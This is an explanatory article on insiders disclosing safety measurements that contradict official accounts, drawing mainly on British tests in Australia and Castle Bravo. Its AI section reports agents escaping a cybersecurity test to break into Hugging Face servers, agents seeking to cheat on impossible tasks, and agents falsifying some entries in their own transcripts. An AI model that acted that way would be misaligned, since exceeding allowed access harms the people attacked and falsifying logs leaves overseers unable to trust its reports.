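# Insider disclosure of safety measurements that contradict official accounts

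## What counts as an insider disclosure of safety data

In 1956, while officials were assuring Australians that British nuclear tests in their country posed no danger, the biochemist Hedley Marston found radioactive iodine in the thyroid glands of sheep and cattle hundreds of kilometres from the explosions. The test programme had commissioned his measurements, and the public did not have them.

An insider disclosure of safety data happens when someone in Marston's position passes such readings to people who can examine or act on them. Cases have occurred in both nuclear weapons testing and nuclear power, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now hold a large amount of safety data that outsiders cannot see.

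### Measurements, estimates and testimony

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or commissioned scientist who has access to a programme's data that the public lacks. The official account is what the responsible organisation or government has told the public about the safety of its activity, whether in a press statement, an answer in parliament or a published report. Disclosure means giving the data, or a statement about it, to someone outside the chain of command responsible for the official account, such as a newspaper, a regulator or even an inspector general within the same government.

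An insider may disclose a measurement, an estimate or testimony. A measurement is a recorded observation made by a stated method. Suppose a technician samples milk from a farm downwind of a nuclear test. The sample's radioactivity, recorded with the date, place and instrument, is a measurement. The radiation dose to a child who drinks the milk for a month is an estimate, because someone has to assume how much the child drinks and how much of the iodine reaches the thyroid. The number of cancers in the region is a further estimate based on the dose. The technician's claim that a manager told staff to throw the sample away is testimony if there is no memo to support it.

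Uncertainty grows along this chain from reading to dose to cancer risk. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence on fallout (radioactive material that falls from the cloud of a nuclear explosion) from tests in Nevada. They judged a person's probability of thyroid cancer more uncertain than the person's dose, particularly because the effect of low doses of iodine is itself uncertain. An official who wants to rebut a disclosure can therefore attack the cancer figure, often with reasonable arguments, without disputing the reading. But most people can't judge the danger from a reading alone, so an insider will usually need to give both the reading and the cancer figure, and it is best to keep them clearly separate.

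The raw record of a reported figure is the original readings, samples, logs or transcripts it came from. Checkability is how far people independent of both the insider and the organisation can test the figure. Testimony is hard to check in this way, but it may be true, and it may help an investigator find relevant records.

### Leaks, protests and reports of crime

Reference works tend to put very different acts under one heading. EBSCO, for example, treats the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, alongside Mark Felt, the FBI official who told *Washington Post* reporters about illegal activity in the Nixon administration. The Pentagon Papers embarrassed the government by contradicting its public statements, but their subject was policy, so readers had to judge decisions and motives. Felt's information concerned lawbreaking and could be judged against the law. Safety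 data can be judged against the official statement itself, for example by checking whether fallout stayed within the area that officials named.

Disputes over values are harder to separate from disclosures of data, because the same people often make both. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned on social media that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, called Coxon a whistleblower. One can test such a case by looking for a figure or record that could be compared with an official statement. Coxon's warning, as the press reported it, contained only predictions and a judgement about the companies' priorities. It may still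 be right, but readers have to weigh it as testimony and argument.

Mixed cases are common. An insider with real data may also think the whole enterprise is immoral, or may lose a job in a dispute over how to handle sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports three such dismissals. The insider's opinions and disputes don't change what the data show.

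### Where the usual definition of whistleblowing strains

Researchers mostly start from a definition that the American management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). In it, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies "that may be able to effect action". Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they must rely on others. Reporting may be part of their job, as it was for Near and Miceli's example of a Defense Department auditor who reported overpricing by an aircraft-parts contractor and then alleged an involuntary transfer.

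Much of this definition fits an insider with safety data. For its own purposes, it also settles a dispute over whether internal reports count. King (1999) recounts that Farrell and Petersen counted only reports to outsiders, whereas Near and Miceli included internal ones. Near and Miceli reasoned that any report that bypasses the chain of command challenges the organisation's authority, whoever receives it.

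The word "illegitimate" makes Near and Miceli's definition hard to apply to safety data. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in calling an activity legitimate if members and society accept the organisation's authority to do it, and they add that a member who tries to change a legitimate activity is not blowing the whistle. Governments authorised nuclear tests, and many citizens supported them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the gravest risks from advanced AI do not yet break any law. An insider can thus hold data of great public importance about an activity that is lawful and widely accepted.

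The definition could still apply if the illegitimate practice is taken to be the false reassurance rather than the activity. This works when officials knew the data and misstated them, but it works badly when they misread the figures or never saw them. The official account can then be wrong without anyone having lied, yet the insider would have to prove misconduct just to report a number.

A commissioned scientist may publish the results in a journal, as Marston eventually did. This also fits the definition of whistleblowing poorly, because most of the journal's readers have no power to halt a test and the paper need not accuse anyone. A rival definition in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* fits no better, since it requires a moral protest outside normal channels and a journal is a scientist's normal channel. It seems more useful to ask whether non-public safety data reached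 people able to check it than whether the person who released it was a whistleblower.

Near and Miceli's account of the process is less affected by these difficulties. They describe four decisions made in a fixed order. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and then whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. In their model, clear evidence makes the observer's first decision easier, and observers are more likely to report if they believe it will do some good. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of their two most important considerations, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. With safety data, the observer must first decide whether the figure is correct and really conflicts with what officials have said.

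### Why it takes an insider

A weapons programme or an AI company runs the instruments, owns the records and issues the public reassurances, so a sceptic cannot repeat the observation as they could in most fields. If the organisation keeps poor records, nobody can recover the missing data later. The National Cancer Institute's *Get the Facts about Exposure to I-131 Radiation* says that record-keeping in the American nuclear test era was incomplete, and that much of the information needed to calculate an individual's dose is unreliable or unavailable.

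The same dependence now exists in AI development. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on computers without supervision) escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer or independent tester had access to it, so none of them could have noticed anything odd beforehand.

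OpenAI then invited an outside evaluator, an independent body with access to an organisation's systems or records in order to assess them. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the non-profit METR and a colleague from Redwood Research counted roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief in "one or two agents". The case falls outside the definition of an insider disclosure, despite the apparent conflict between the figures, because the evaluators were not insiders and "one or two" is the newspaper's summary of what people had believed, not a quotation from OpenAI. The evaluators still depended on OpenAI, which set the dates within the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information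 from the published text.

### Radiation units

Nuclear disputes involve four radiation quantities, and officials and critics sometimes fail to address each other's claims because they use different ones. The definitions below follow *Measuring Radiation*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the conversions come from ORISE's *How to Measure Radiation*, guidance for managing radiation accidents.

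| Quantity | Older unit | International unit | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: how many atoms in a material decay in a given time | curie (Ci) | becquerel (Bq), one decay per second | 1 Ci = 37 billion Bq |
| Exposure: radiation travelling through the air | roentgen (R) | coulomb per kilogram (C/kg) | 1 R = 0.000258 C/kg |
| Absorbed dose: energy that radiation deposits in a body or object | rad | gray (Gy) | 1 rad = 0.01 Gy |
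| Dose equivalent: absorbed dose, adjusted for the medical effect of the type of radiation | rem | sievert (Sv) | 1 rem = 0.01 Sv |

For practical purposes, the NRC treats one roentgen, one rad and one rem as equal. This works for beta and gamma radiation, but alpha particles and neutrons do more damage for the same energy, so their dose is higher in rem than in rad. Converting curies to rem requires a model of how the material reached the body, because curies measure the material's activity and rem measure a person's dose. A million becquerels equal only 27 millionths of a curie, so an accurate figure in the millions of becquerels can still describe a small amount. A rem, by contrast, is a large unit. A passenger on a coast-to-coast flight across the United States receives about a thousandth of a rem.

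Iodine-131 matters more than any other substance in the fallout cases. It settles on pasture, cows and goats eat the grass, the iodine passes into their milk, and the thyroid of whoever drinks the milk collects it. Children face the highest risk, since they drink more milk and their thyroids are still developing. Its half-life is eight days, so the share left after *t* days is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/8}$$

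An eighth of the iodine-131 remains after 24 days, and about a thousandth after 80. A sample that shows 100 becquerels of iodine-131 on day 24 contained about 800 on the day of the explosion, so a reading without a date is nearly useless. Milk from a shop usually contained less iodine-131 than milk straight from the farm because more of it had decayed during processing and transport.

CancerNetwork reports that the Nevada tests gave people in the 48 contiguous states an average thyroid dose of 2 rads. In the five worst counties the average was between 12 and 16 rads, and young children received several times more than adults. Government scientists estimated these doses decades after the iodine had gone.

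### The vocabulary of AI testing

In an AI safety test, or evaluation, the developer gives a model a set of tasks under controlled conditions and scores the results. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as break into a computer, and others measure what it tends to do, such as refuse a harmful request. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, measures what a model can do. An agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a scrap of data that proves it got in. A program then scores the attempt. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not let anyone in, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat were stuck on these tasks. The pass rate from such a test is a measurement, but readers need to know about the impossible tasks to interpret it.

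A transcript is the log of what an AI system wrote and did during a run, sometimes including its written reasoning, or "chain of thought". It is the closest thing in AI to an instrument reading, but it has two weaknesses that a reading of iodine in milk does not. The first is volume. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, so some of its figures, such as the share of messages that concerned the attack, are better treated as estimates. The second is that the system being tested can interfere with its own log. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale.

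The official account in AI is usually a safety report, called a system card, that the developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of biological and chemical weapons knowledge, hacking, harmful requests and behaviour as an agent, and compares the results with those of earlier models. Some of the results are unflattering. In one set of agent tests, run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also publishes a separate, redacted *Risk Report* (2026), with sections on unreleased models and on the limits of its own analysis.

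A refusal rate is a count, and an insider with the transcripts could show that someone had counted wrongly. Other statements in these documents are judgements. For example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low". It had raised that rating from "very low" in the system card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An insider can't refute such a rating with a single log. They have to show either that the company left out evidence or that the evidence it used supports a different rating, which takes much more work than correcting a number.

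### The steps in order

For the person who holds the data, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Put the exact figure beside the exact official statement, and check that both concern the same quantity, place and period.
2. Assemble whatever would let a stranger test the figure: the method, the date, the instrument or software version and, where possible, the raw record.
3. Decide when to disclose, how much to include and who should receive it.
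4. Before anything leaves the building, find out whether the law would treat the act as a protected disclosure, a report for which it forbids retaliation. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, prosecution and any other harm that someone imposes because of the disclosure.
5. Disclose, then compare the organisation's reply with the figure.

Near and Miceli begin their paper with a disgruntled employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws at a nuclear power plant. They list the possible responses: attribute the claim to sour grapes, dismiss it as a technicality, or investigate. To choose well, an editor or regulator first has to establish whether the employee is offering a measurement, an estimate or testimony, and which official statement it contradicts. The next step is to look for evidence that neither the employee nor the plant controls. The recipient then puts the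 figure to the organisation and checks whether the answer addresses the figure or the employee. These steps come before deciding how much to believe, and whether to publish, open an inquiry or wait for more evidence.

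## Checking that the data and the official statement really conflict

Whether a figure contradicts an official statement depends on the statement's wording. Finding radioactive iodine in one sheep's thyroid disproves "no iodine was present", but it doesn't contradict "the average dose was low" and is only weak evidence against "nobody came to harm". If an insider uses an accurate figure to dispute a statement it doesn't contradict, the organisation can truthfully deny that the two conflict.

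### What would refute the statement

| Official statement | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| "None was found" | One sound detection |
| "It was below the limit" | One comparable reading above the limit |
| "It was low on average" | Enough readings to show the distribution |
| "It was harmless" | A dose, and a model of the risk at that dose |
| "This is everything" | One omitted event |

"None was found" is ambiguous. If it means that none was present, a reliable detection by anyone disproves it. If it means only that a particular laboratory detected none, the insider needs that laboratory's own records to disprove it.

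When an official says that contamination stayed within a limit, the insider has to know which limit the official meant and where it applied. Before the 1956 tests at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert, the federal cabinet approved a contamination limit called Level A. *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, 1985) concluded that mainland fallout from two tests off Western Australia earlier that year stayed under Level A. After the first Maralinga explosion, however, readings exceeded it at places beyond the town of Coober Pedy. Fallout at Port Hedland, on the west coast, met the standard of the time but exceeded the dose levels that later applied to the general public.

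An average can be correct without reassuring the people who received the highest doses. In *Australian participants in British nuclear tests in Australia*, Carter, Robotham and colleagues (2006) estimated that participants received a mean dose of 2.8 millisieverts from the tests, slightly more than an Australian's natural background dose in a year. But 79% received less than 1 millisievert and 4% received more than 20, so one veteran with a dose of 50 millisieverts would not contradict the mean. Publishing the spread is usually better than attacking the average. Harold Knapp's study of milk near the Nevada test site, made inside the US Atomic Energy Commission, dealt with a similar gap between average and high doses.

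A claim that an exposure was harmless is the hardest to refute, because someone has to convert a reading to a dose and then estimate the risk from that dose. In *Public health impact of fallout from British nuclear weapons tests in Australia*, Wise and Moroney (1992) had to account for radiation from outside the body, contaminated food, inhaled air and drinking water. They had few fallout measurements for the 1952 and 1953 tests, so they built statistical models from the size of each bomb and the track of its cloud. Officials who call an exposure harmless ought to have made similar estimates, and an insider can ask to see them. If there are none, the statement is unsupported, which is a serious criticism but doesn't show that the statement is false.

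An omission is much easier to show, provided the official claimed to be giving a full account. If a report covers only "selected incidents", leaving others out doesn't contradict it, however many there are.

### Comparing like with like

After finding the right type of statement, the insider still has to check that it concerns the same thing as the figure. Most mismatches are in the place, date, unit, background level or detection limit.

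Fallout is patchy. Marston (1958), in *The Accumulation of Radioactive Iodine in the Thyroids of Grazing Animals*, reported that some of the highest concentrations came from animals grazing 1,500 to 2,000 miles from the explosions. A clean reading near a test site is therefore little evidence that a distant farm is clean, and it may be correct even if the farm's reading is high.

Sampling dates matter because iodine-131 decays so fast that a clean sample taken two months after an explosion is no evidence that the pasture was clean in the first week. Secondary accounts can also get dates wrong. *Atomic fallout and the corruption of science* (Green, 2001), a review of Roger Cross's book about Marston, refers to a Maralinga test on 7 September 1956, but the first explosion there was on 27 September. An insider who repeated this small error would give officials an easy correction to make.

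Units in old papers need particular care. Marston gave results in millimicrocuries, now called nanocuries (billionths of a curie). *Thyroid Radioactivity after Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Gomar, Trum and colleagues, 1957) uses the same unit for American animals and people. A reader who misses the "milli" overstates the result a thousandfold. Two doses in the same unit may also refer to different parts of the body. In 1956 the international commission on radiation protection agreed on a limit for members of the public of 0.5 rem a year to the whole body. Several rem to the thyroid alone would not breach that limit, since the thyroid is one small gland.

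A radiation counter registers something even when the sample is clean. In Marston's work the usual background was 50 counts in 100 seconds. Such counts vary at random by roughly their own square root, here about 7, so a gland that gave 60 would prove nothing. Some sheep thyroids gave 800. If both counts lasted 100 seconds, the difference divided by its expected random variation is

$$\frac{800-50}{\sqrt{800+50}}\approx 26$$

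A result above 3 is already hard to put down to chance. It shows that the gland is radioactive, but not that the source is iodine. One way to check for iodine is to count the gland again after eight days. If the source is iodine, the 750 counts above background should have fallen to about 375, while the background stays at 50.

The detection limit is the smallest amount that an instrument can reliably tell from background. "None detected" means "less than the limit", and the official statement may not give that limit. AWE, the organisation that builds Britain's nuclear warheads, has reported that film badges showed a measurable dose for only a minority of test participants. The others could still have received doses too small for their badges to register. Film badges also miss radioactive dust that a person has inhaled.

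### Marston's survey

In 1955 the British authorities asked the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the Australian government's research body, to help with biological experiments at the coming tests. Hedley Marston, who headed its biochemistry division, led a survey of iodine-131 in the thyroids of animals grazing north and north-east of Maralinga, using British instruments. According to Green, Marston was not clearly bound by secrecy.

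Marston started collecting thyroids in March 1956, before the year's first explosion, to learn how the readings varied with the seasons. The early start gave the survey a baseline and meant that Marston was already measuring when Britain exploded two bombs at the Monte Bello Islands, off Western Australia, in May and June.

The 800-count readings came from sheep at Bourke and Marree, both far to the east, after the first of these explosions. After the second, some specimens gave between 8,000 and 24,000 counts per 100 seconds, or 160 to 480 times background. The Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee, scientists appointed by the Australian government to judge whether each test was safe, nevertheless told the prime minister that "all contamination of the mainland was near the low limit of detection". The Royal Commission found that Marston's results contradicted this. This is the clearest conflict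 in the affair because the committee made a claim about how much radioactivity was present, and Marston had measured it.

The same report to the prime minister said that Britain's Atomic Weapons Research Establishment had estimated that even 34,000 counts per 100 seconds corresponded to 0.03% of the permissible dose and so had no significance. Marston's counts were not enough to refute this. Testing it would have required the counter's efficiency, the weight of the gland and the permissible dose that the British had used, including whether that dose was meant for a sheep, a worker or a member of the public.

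Marston also wanted to know whether sheep inhaled the iodine as the cloud passed or ate it with the grass for weeks afterwards. A controlled feeding experiment can separate the two, since animals that breathe the same air but eat different feed should differ only in what they swallow. Green reports that the experiments showed most of the exposure came from feed. This undercut any assurance based on a cloud passing quickly. It also suggested that iodine reached people through food, although the experiments did not measure what people ate.

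Four more explosions followed at Maralinga in September and October, and iodine levels in the thyroids rose again. On 11 October Britain fired the third bomb of the series, and Marston's equipment detected its cloud passing over Adelaide, the state capital. McClelland and colleagues later concluded that the bomb should not have been fired in the prevailing conditions, which also led to minor contamination of Maralinga village.

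### The assurances

In a report to the physicist Leslie Martin, who chaired the safety committee, Marston quoted the committee's public statements, including an "unequivocal assurance" that the fallout was "completely innocuous" and that there was "no possible risk of danger or harm to any person". Marston called them "the opposite of reassuring". In June the acting prime minister, Arthur Fadden, had told Parliament that the Monte Bello operation had gone ahead "without any risk to life or property on the mainland or elsewhere".

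These are statements that the fallout was harmless, so a count from a sheep's thyroid does not disprove them. But they were absolute, and nobody could justifiably promise "no possible risk" when scientists disagreed about the effects of low doses, as the committee acknowledged. The committee was more careful in private. In August 1956 it told the cabinet that it could not prevent radioactivity from falling on the mainland, and that its task was to keep the amount too low to hurt anyone outside the danger areas. An insider who had seen both the public and private statements could have shown the conflict by publishing them together, without calculating a dose.

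Martin reportedly went further and claimed that animal thyroids tested after a Maralinga explosion showed no evidence of radioactive iodine. Marston's survey is directly relevant to this "none was found" statement. Green thinks it almost certain that Martin was lying or that subordinates had lied to him. The thyroid data can't show that, because Martin might have been describing different animals or a test with a poor detection limit. Our source for Martin's claim is a review of Cross's book, and the Royal Commission's account of the dispute does not mention it. An editor would want the original press report before accusing anyone of denying that iodine was found.

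### From nanocuries to a dose

Marston found up to 144 nanocuries of iodine-131 in a sheep's thyroid, and up to 70 nanocuries per gram of tissue. Cattle thyroids held more in total, up to 830 nanocuries, but at most 37 per gram, because they are much larger. The dose to the gland depends on the amount per gram.

A microcurie is 37,000 decays a second, or about 3.2 billion a day. If each decay deposited one million electronvolts (1 MeV) in the tissue, a microcurie per gram would deliver 51.2 rad a day. Iodine-131 deposits about 0.19 MeV per decay in the gland, mostly through beta particles. Seventy nanocuries is 0.070 microcuries, so the dose rate is

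$$51.2 \times 0.070 \times 0.19 \approx 0.68 \text{ rad a day}$$

This rate falls as the iodine decays and the body excretes it. Suppose that the two processes together halve the amount in the gland every seven days. The total dose from then on is the starting rate multiplied by the average time that an iodine atom stays in the gland:

$$0.68 \times \frac{7}{\ln 2} \approx 0.68 \times 10.1 \approx 7 \text{ rad}$$

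The result applies to a sheep that lived on and ate no more contaminated grass. Marston's sheep had been slaughtered, and had already received some dose by then. The calculation also helps check the unit. If the figure had been in microcuries, the calculated dose to the thyroid would have been about 7,000 rad, and Marston would hardly have accepted that the iodine was not a serious hazard, as the Royal Commission says he did.

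An American survey from the same year offers a comparison for Marston's 7 rad. *Radioactivity in animal thyroid glands* put the average weekly thyroid dose to sheep at 120 milli-rep (the rep was a forerunner of the rad and nearly the same size) and judged it apparently harmless to the animals. The gland would receive half of Marston's 7 rad in the first week, and that half is nearly 30 times the American figure. But this compares the most contaminated gland in one country with the average in another, and publishing the comparison without saying so would be unfair.

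None of this arithmetic is needed to refute a statement of "no iodine". A thyroid with a hundredth as much iodine would still refute it, as long as the thyroid came from an animal the statement covered.

The arithmetic doesn't disprove "no harm to people". An adult's thyroid weighs about 20 grams, so the same 144 nanocuries would give an adult roughly 0.7 rad, a tenth of the dose to the sheep. A one-year-old's thyroid weighs about 2 grams, much like a sheep's, so the same amount would give a child close to 7 rad, well above the average of 2 rad that Americans received from the Nevada tests. But Marston's survey measured iodine in animal thyroids, not milk, so it can't show whether any Australian child took in that much or fell ill as a result.

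Later work hasn't closed that gap. McClelland and colleagues thought the fallout had probably caused cancers in Australia but could not say how many. Helen Caldicott, an anti-nuclear campaigner who entered medical school in Adelaide in 1956, is sure that the tests raised cancer rates there. But in an interview published by LABRATS, a campaign for people affected by nuclear tests, she conceded that "we don't have any evidence" and said she knew of no study of the city's population.

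### Twenty months to publication

Marston had a report ready by about the end of 1956, and the paper appeared in August 1958. Between those dates, Britain exploded three more bombs at Maralinga.

Part of the dispute concerned weapon secrets. Two of Marston's figures showed the gamma spectrum of fallout at Adelaide, which is the amount of radiation it gave off at each energy. A foreign expert could have used the spectra to work out features of the bomb. In July 1957 William Penney, the British scientist in charge of the tests, asked for the figures to be removed. He wrote that the request had nothing to do with radiological safety, and the following month he added that he did not want to stop Marston "saying that there was some fallout well below tolerance levels on Adelaide". Nobody could explain the technical reason to Marston without revealing the secret. Frederick White of the CSIRO predicted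 that Marston would see the request as an attempt to hide the contamination of Adelaide.

But Marston agreed to the deletions on 19 August 1957, a year before publication, so weapon secrets don't account for the whole delay. The safety committee was also angry that early drafts had criticised its integrity, and objected to the section on strontium. Green, following Cross, describes repeated delaying tactics, conditions that the committee had no authority to impose, and a demand to see the final manuscript. Ernest Titterton, who had by then succeeded Martin as the committee's chair, wrote a reply for the same journal with two co-authors, and Marston wrote an answer. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet, who sat on the journal's editorial board and chaired the government's radiation advisory committee, suggested that both sides withdraw, and they did. Burnet feared that the press would portray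 the exchange as either government interference in science or left-wing interference in defence.

Marston had hoped that the paper would add to the controversy over the tests, but only *Stock and Land*, a national farmers' newspaper, covered it. Cross suspects that the government put pressure on the daily papers. That is possible, though Green quotes it as Cross's judgement of what was "most likely" and cites no document. Journalists may also have missed the conflict because the paper's abstract gives concentrations of iodine in livestock, in a unit that few editors would have recognised, and doesn't mention any official statement to compare them with.

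### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, which the Australian government set up in 1984, concluded that nobody had suppressed any of the iodine results, since they all appeared in the 1958 paper, and that Marston had readily agreed to drop the two figures. It called the committee's treatment of the paper "very high-handed" but thought that Penney had not really objected to Marston's speculation about health once the bomb data were removed.

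The Commission also recorded a scientific weakness in Marston's work. He was worried about radioactive strontium, which lodges in bone, and treated the iodine mainly as a sign that strontium was also entering the food supply, but he made no specific measurements of strontium. The Commission noted that the two elements are now known to behave differently in the environment, and that the iodine was the greater concern, particularly in milk. Burnet complained that the original manuscript had "an emotional colour that made it unacceptable to a scientific journal", although he regarded the factual errors in the published version as trivial.

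McClelland and colleagues concluded that the committee was at times deceitful and that it allowed unsafe firings. They found that after the second Monte Bello explosion it misled the minister by reporting that the cloud had not crossed the coast, and that its report to the prime minister was also misleading. Marston was therefore right that the official account was wrong. But the Commission also found that fallout on the mainland stayed under Level A, so for Monte Bello the committee could truthfully have said that the fallout was within limits. It went further than it needed to by denying that the cloud had crossed the coast.

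The finding on suppression is narrower than it sounds. The figures did come out, but only after the last major test in Australia, too late to affect any decision about whether to go ahead with one.

### When the insider says that the readings were invented

Marston had a number to compare with an official statement, whereas Doug Rickard admitted that official numbers were worthless. Rickard worked for the Department of Supply in the health physics team at Maralinga, which issued radiation instruments to people entering the contaminated areas. Smith (1983), *A-test man faked fallout figures*, quotes him as saying, "We faked the results." He says that the dosimeters issued to hundreds of people did not work because the batteries for charging them were flat, so he estimated the dose each person might have received and wrote that down.

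The technical part is plausible. Veterans' Affairs New Zealand's *Research on NZ at Nuclear testing 1957 1958* records that film badges and quartz-fibre dosimeters were used at Maralinga in 1956. A quartz-fibre dosimeter holds an electric charge that radiation gradually drains, and the loss of charge gives the dose. Nobody can set it to zero without a working charger.

If the admission is true, it removes the evidence that the doses were low, but it does not show that anyone received a high dose. Rickard claimed to know that some of the recorded doses were guesses. A headline saying that veterans received dangerous doses would go beyond that claim.

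The Ministry of Defence in London replied that film badges were the primary method of measuring exposure at Maralinga, but admitted that dosimeters were also used. This answer is relevant, and someone could check it by comparing the dosimeter entries with badge readings for the same people on the same days, if those survive. Real dosimeter readings should rise and fall with the badge readings, whereas guesses would probably follow them poorly and bunch around convenient values. Rickard also complained about the badges, saying that one of his own had turned too black for the equipment to read.

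Rickard's claim is limited to the time he worked at Maralinga, which the Australian government confirmed was July 1957 to June 1959. That period includes the three explosions of late 1957 and some smaller trials, but none of the 1956 tests. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that the dose records for the 1956 Maralinga tests may be incomplete and inaccurate, but this doesn't support Rickard's claim because those records date from before he arrived.

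Another part of the story fits other evidence better. Rickard described finding, at a bomb site, metal particles that proved to be cobalt-60, which is highly radioactive. McClelland and colleagues confirmed that a weapon that was exploded there in 1957 contained cobalt-60 as a tracer, and that the scattered pellets were found by accident many months later. Harry Turner, the Australian health physics representative, agreed in evidence to the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 1984) that the British had not told him about the cobalt. Turner's letter to the British about the pellets is dated 11 July 1958, when Rickard was on the staff. This makes it more likely that Rickard remembered real events at Maralinga, but it doesn't test the claim about the batteries.

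Rickard also had a compensation claim for bone marrow damage, which gave him a reason to cast doubt on the records. But he was admitting that he had falsified safety data himself.

The veterans' health does not settle the matter. Carter and colleagues found 23% more cancers among participants than expected, but no link between cancer and radiation dose, and they suggested smoking and asbestos as likely causes of part of the excess. Errors in the doses would make a real link harder to find, so bad records would weaken the finding that there was none. But the researchers reconstructed doses partly from test data and from models of what people did and where, so false dosimeter entries would damage the reconstruction only where it used them. Anyone pressing Rickard's claim today would have to show where it did.

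## How physical traces let outsiders check nuclear test claims

A government that tests a nuclear weapon controls its own instruments and archives, but not where the debris lands. Marston could work from sheep that had grazed far from Maralinga, and others have worked from ash on a ship's deck. The mixture of radioactive substances in such debris depends partly on how the weapon works, and each substance decays at a rate that any laboratory can measure. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, but seismographs in other countries record the shock. An AI company's internal tests leave almost no such traces outside the company, apart from some agents' public logs.

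Outsiders can usually tell with confidence from a physical trace whether fallout reached a place, and sometimes what type of weapon produced it. Traces are less reliable for estimating a person's dose, which also depends on when the person arrived, where they stood and what they ate or drank.

### Castle Bravo and the first statements

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Experiment in Annihilation*, citing the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, puts the expected yield at four to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield at about fourteen. The wind carried the fallout east, over inhabited atolls and the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard.

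On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders to Kwajalein Island as a planned precaution. It acknowledged that they had unexpectedly been exposed to some radioactivity, but said that none had burns and all were well. Three days later the Lucky Dragon reached its home port with a sick crew, and the Japanese press soon reported the crew's illness.

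Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, gave reporters a fuller account on 31 March, just after returning from the Pacific. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1954) denied that the test had ever been "out of control" and put the yield at about double the estimate. He said that the islanders had seemed to him "well and happy" and that the boat "must have been well within the danger area". He also said that chemicals in the burnt coral had probably caused the fishermen's skin lesions, and that any radioactivity in the ocean currents would become undetectable within 500 miles.

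Strauss based the boat's position on a remark attributed to its skipper, who saw the flash and heard the explosion six minutes later. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a six-minute delay puts the boat about 122 kilometres, or 76 miles, from the test. The Nuclear Museum puts it 80 miles east, which suggests the skipper's timing was good. But the eastern edge of the danger area was close to that distance, and an error of one minute would move the boat nearly 13 miles, so the delay couldn't show that the boat was "well within" the area. Historians generally place it just outside. The boat's position affected blame and compensation, and Japanese diplomats first cited it in the Embassy of Japan's *Aide-Memoire* (1954) to Washington.

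The explanation for the skin lesions had some chemical basis, since intense heat turns coral into quicklime, which burns wet skin. But quicklime acts quickly, whereas radiation burns take days or weeks to appear. *Thyroid Hypofunction Appearing as a Delayed Manifestation of Accidental Exposure* (Larsen, Conard and colleagues, 1978) reports that the islanders' burns began about two weeks after the fallout. A doctor who recorded when each lesion appeared could have told the two causes apart without any help from the AEC.

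Strauss's claim about the currents was the easiest to test, since anyone with a ship could take samples. That summer a Japanese government expedition on the *Shunkotsu Maru* found radioactive seawater well over 500 miles from Bikini. Strauss had said that nobody would be able to detect radioactivity that far away, though the finding didn't show that the water was dangerous.

### What the ash gave away

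The crew had brought home white ash on the deck, on their clothes and in their hair. Chemists in Japan, including a group under Kenjiro Kimura at the University of Tokyo, dissolved samples, separated the elements and measured how fast the radioactivity of each fraction fell. They found mostly fission products, the fragments left whenever uranium or plutonium splits. They also found uranium-237, which has a half-life of about a week and hardly exists in nature.

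Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist from Osaka who had examined the boat, took the Japanese results to Europe and shared them with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at a London hospital. In 1944, Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He had no access to American data on Bravo, but he knew enough physics to interpret the ash.

Uranium-237 forms when a very fast neutron hits an atom of ordinary uranium, uranium-238, and knocks a neutron out of it. Few neutrons from fission have enough energy to do this, but neutrons from the fusion of heavy hydrogen have more than enough. A substantial amount of uranium-237 therefore meant that a lot of ordinary uranium had surrounded the fusion fuel, and the same fast neutrons would also have split much of that uranium. Rotblat concluded that the bomb worked in three stages: a fission explosion set off fusion, which then set off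 a much larger round of fission in cheap, ordinary uranium. He published the argument in the *Atomic Scientists' Journal* in 1955.

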